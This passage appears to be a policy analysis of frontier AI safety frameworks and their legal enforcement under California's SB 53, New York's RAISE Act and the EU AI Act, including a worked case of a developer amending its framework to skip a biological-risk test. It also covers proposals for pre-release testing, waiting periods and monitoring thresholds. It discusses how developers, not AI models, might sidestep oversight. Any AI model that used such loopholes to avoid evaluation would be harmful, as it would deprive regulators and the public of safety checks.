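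Meta has also softened the consequence attached to its highest threshold. In version 1.1, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk. Version 2 replaced the label "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also made the threshold easier to cross, since a model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario rather than "uniquely enable" one. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous", which is a fair description of the trigger but less so of the consequence. The practical difference in the consequence may be small, because the old promise applied only to risks that Meta could not mitigate, and the new text still allows development to continue only if safeguards bring the risk down.

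One of Meta's rules is nearly automatic. Meta first gives a model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. Delay in testing therefore delays the release, whereas under OpenAI's framework a model can remain unclassified while staff do more research. Meta also sets numerical thresholds that outsiders can check. For example, before releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge, it expects the model to give safe answers to at least 80% of the questions in a particular test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards. The 40% threshold is not very demanding, since the tricks could still succeed more than half the time.

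xAI's framework gives outsiders much less to work with. The previous version, from xAI (2025), promised "quantitative thresholds", but the 2026 text refers to "risk tiers" without listing them. xAI will proceed only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable", and the sentence does not identify who determines this. A critic could hardly prove that xAI had broken such a rule, because the company would only have to reply that it had considered the risk acceptable.

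### What the law adds

According to TensorFeed, California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. Failing to follow the framework can therefore violate state law. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has much the same design.

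The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. One way for developers to show that they comply is to sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and keep its commitments, which include adopting a framework and following it. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

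| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to it; the Act's own duties bind everyone covered |
| How may it amend the framework? | At any time, but it must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days | Much as in California | With a log of changes, sent to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
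| Who checks? | The Attorney General, with no compulsory outside audit | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Is the penalty automatic? | No, the Attorney General must sue | No, the Attorney General must sue | No, the Commission decides whether to fine |

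Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315, so developers may have to satisfy several states at once.

None of the penalties in the table is automatic. An official has to learn of the breach and decide to pursue it before the developer pays anything. Gujarat's pollution board left many recorded violations unpunished because it did not pursue them. The California act makes breaches somewhat easier to discover by protecting certain employees who report violations and requiring developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

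The size of the penalty matters too. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, and the European maximum is $600 million. If releasing a model early brings in an extra $1 million a day, the developer earns back the Californian fine in a day. The fine may still deter a company that fears the publicity of a lawsuit more than the payment.

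A legal duty to follow the framework may also lead a company that fears lawsuits to publish less precise promises and keep the exact numbers in internal documents. Meta's 75% figure gives an attorney general a fact to investigate, unlike xAI's "acceptable". SB 53 limits this problem by listing topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer defines its thresholds, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds.

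A developer can also keep its voluntary promises separate from its legal ones. OpenAI (2026) has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If only the first document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, OpenAI could break a stricter promise in the second without violating the act's duty to comply with its framework. But an attorney general might argue that both count, and the act separately prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

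An early dispute under SB 53 was about how to read such a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model rated High for cyberattack capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The Midas Project could publicise its complaint, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty in court.

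### A skipped evaluation

Suppose a developer's framework requires a three-week test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer plans to release a new model on 1 June, but by 25 May it has not started the test.

The developer could amend the framework that day to let a model similar to its predecessor rely on the predecessor's results, and then release the model on time. Under SB 53 the developer has until 24 June to publish the change and its reasons, so people may use the model for more than three weeks before anyone outside learns that the rule has changed. The developer has not broken its framework, which no longer required the test on 1 June. The Attorney General would have a case only if the new text left out something the act requires or the developer made a misleading statement.

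In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have to send the amended framework to the AI Office within five business days. More importantly, the AI Act would still require the developer to evaluate the model properly, even after the amendment. The AI Office could reject the claim that the old results were good enough, and the Commission could then fine the developer.

Suppose the developer leaves the framework unchanged, skips the test and says nothing. It has violated SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million. When it releases the new model, it must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. If the report implies that the test took place, that may be a second violation. If the report omits the test, a careful reader could notice the gap by comparing it with the framework. But if the chance of a successful lawsuit is 20%, the expected fine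 for a single violation is at most $200,000, probably much less than the cost of a three-week delay.

The developer might also admit that it skipped the test and explain why, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations in 2024. Outsiders would benefit most from this choice because they would learn about the breach and could judge the excuse. But it would also give the Attorney General evidence of a violation, while a developer that amended its framework a week earlier would have nothing to admit. California's law treats the amendment most leniently, even though the model is released untested in every case.

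The Attorney General could reduce this difference by being lenient with developers that report their own breaches promptly. Lawmakers could instead require a delay before any amendment that weakens a framework takes effect, as Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules. With a delay of 30 days, the change made on 25 May would take effect on 24 June, too late to excuse the release on 1 June.

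### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* describes it as a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised to monitor the risks of their own systems. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is more ambitious than SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 does not require an outside audit. But a company that ignores the accord faces no fine, and any consequences of a bad audit would be up to the company, its investors or the public.

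El Colombiano reported that the US government briefly made Anthropic suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models after their public release in June. The government has since set up a process for evaluating the most powerful models before release. Participation is voluntary, and Google chose to give the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but did not think it was enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a single company could put the public at risk by backing away from its voluntary commitments.

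### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei published his own plan for legislation on 30 November. Loss of control, Amodei wrote, depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", referring to a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his description of the plan as "an early outline" and lists its main elements:

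1. Developers would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block those it considered unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

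InfoCom added that federal law would set only minimum requirements, so states could still adopt stricter ones. Complying with the new rules would not exempt a company from liability if its model harmed someone.

The waiting period would be the easiest part for lawmakers to make automatic. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, the developer could not use it to help build a successor until 30 April under a 60-day rule, or 30 May under a 90-day rule. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei compared the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if each new model took no time to build, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's own trial period of 14 days would allow 26. Someone would still have to decide when a model was finished and whether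 a later version counted as new, and a developer in a hurry would have reason to call a new model an update.

The power to block a model requires more judgement, and published accounts differ on who would exercise it. Common Dreams says the government would hold this power, while Gupta describes government-approved testing and outside audits that could stop a deployment. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out the tests and the law would allow blocking under certain conditions. A statute would have to specify whether a failed test stops the model at once or only allows an official to stop it. It would also have to specify who could grant a waiver, how long it would last and what penalty a company would face for training in secret.

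The prospects for Amodei's plan are uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the new Democratic majorities in Congress to take more interest in regulation from January, but thought the White House might resist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed going further than the plan by banning AI too powerful for people to control.

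OpenAI published its proposal later the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A News reported that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each threshold, and that the first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. If every developer had to meet the same requirement, a cautious one would fall less far behind its rivals and would no longer have reason to relax its safeguards because a rival's were weak.

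OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a whole passage the probability p, and the passage consists of N pieces, then

perplexity = p^(−1/N).

Better predictions give a lower perplexity, but the score also depends on how a model divides text into pieces, which varies between models. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰. A model that divides it into 10 pieces has a perplexity of 16, and one that divides it into 20 has a perplexity of 4, although they predict the passage equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring predictions per character, but they would also have to agree on the test passages.

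Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November. InfoCom separately reported that he acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A threshold based on such scores would look precise but would still depend on a record that the developer controls.

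InfoCom also noted that OpenAI had not specified how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but the proposal does not specify who would decide when the techniques had improved enough. If the developers decided together, they would all gain from being lenient. A regulator could be stricter, but would need access to the models and the authority to stop a training run.
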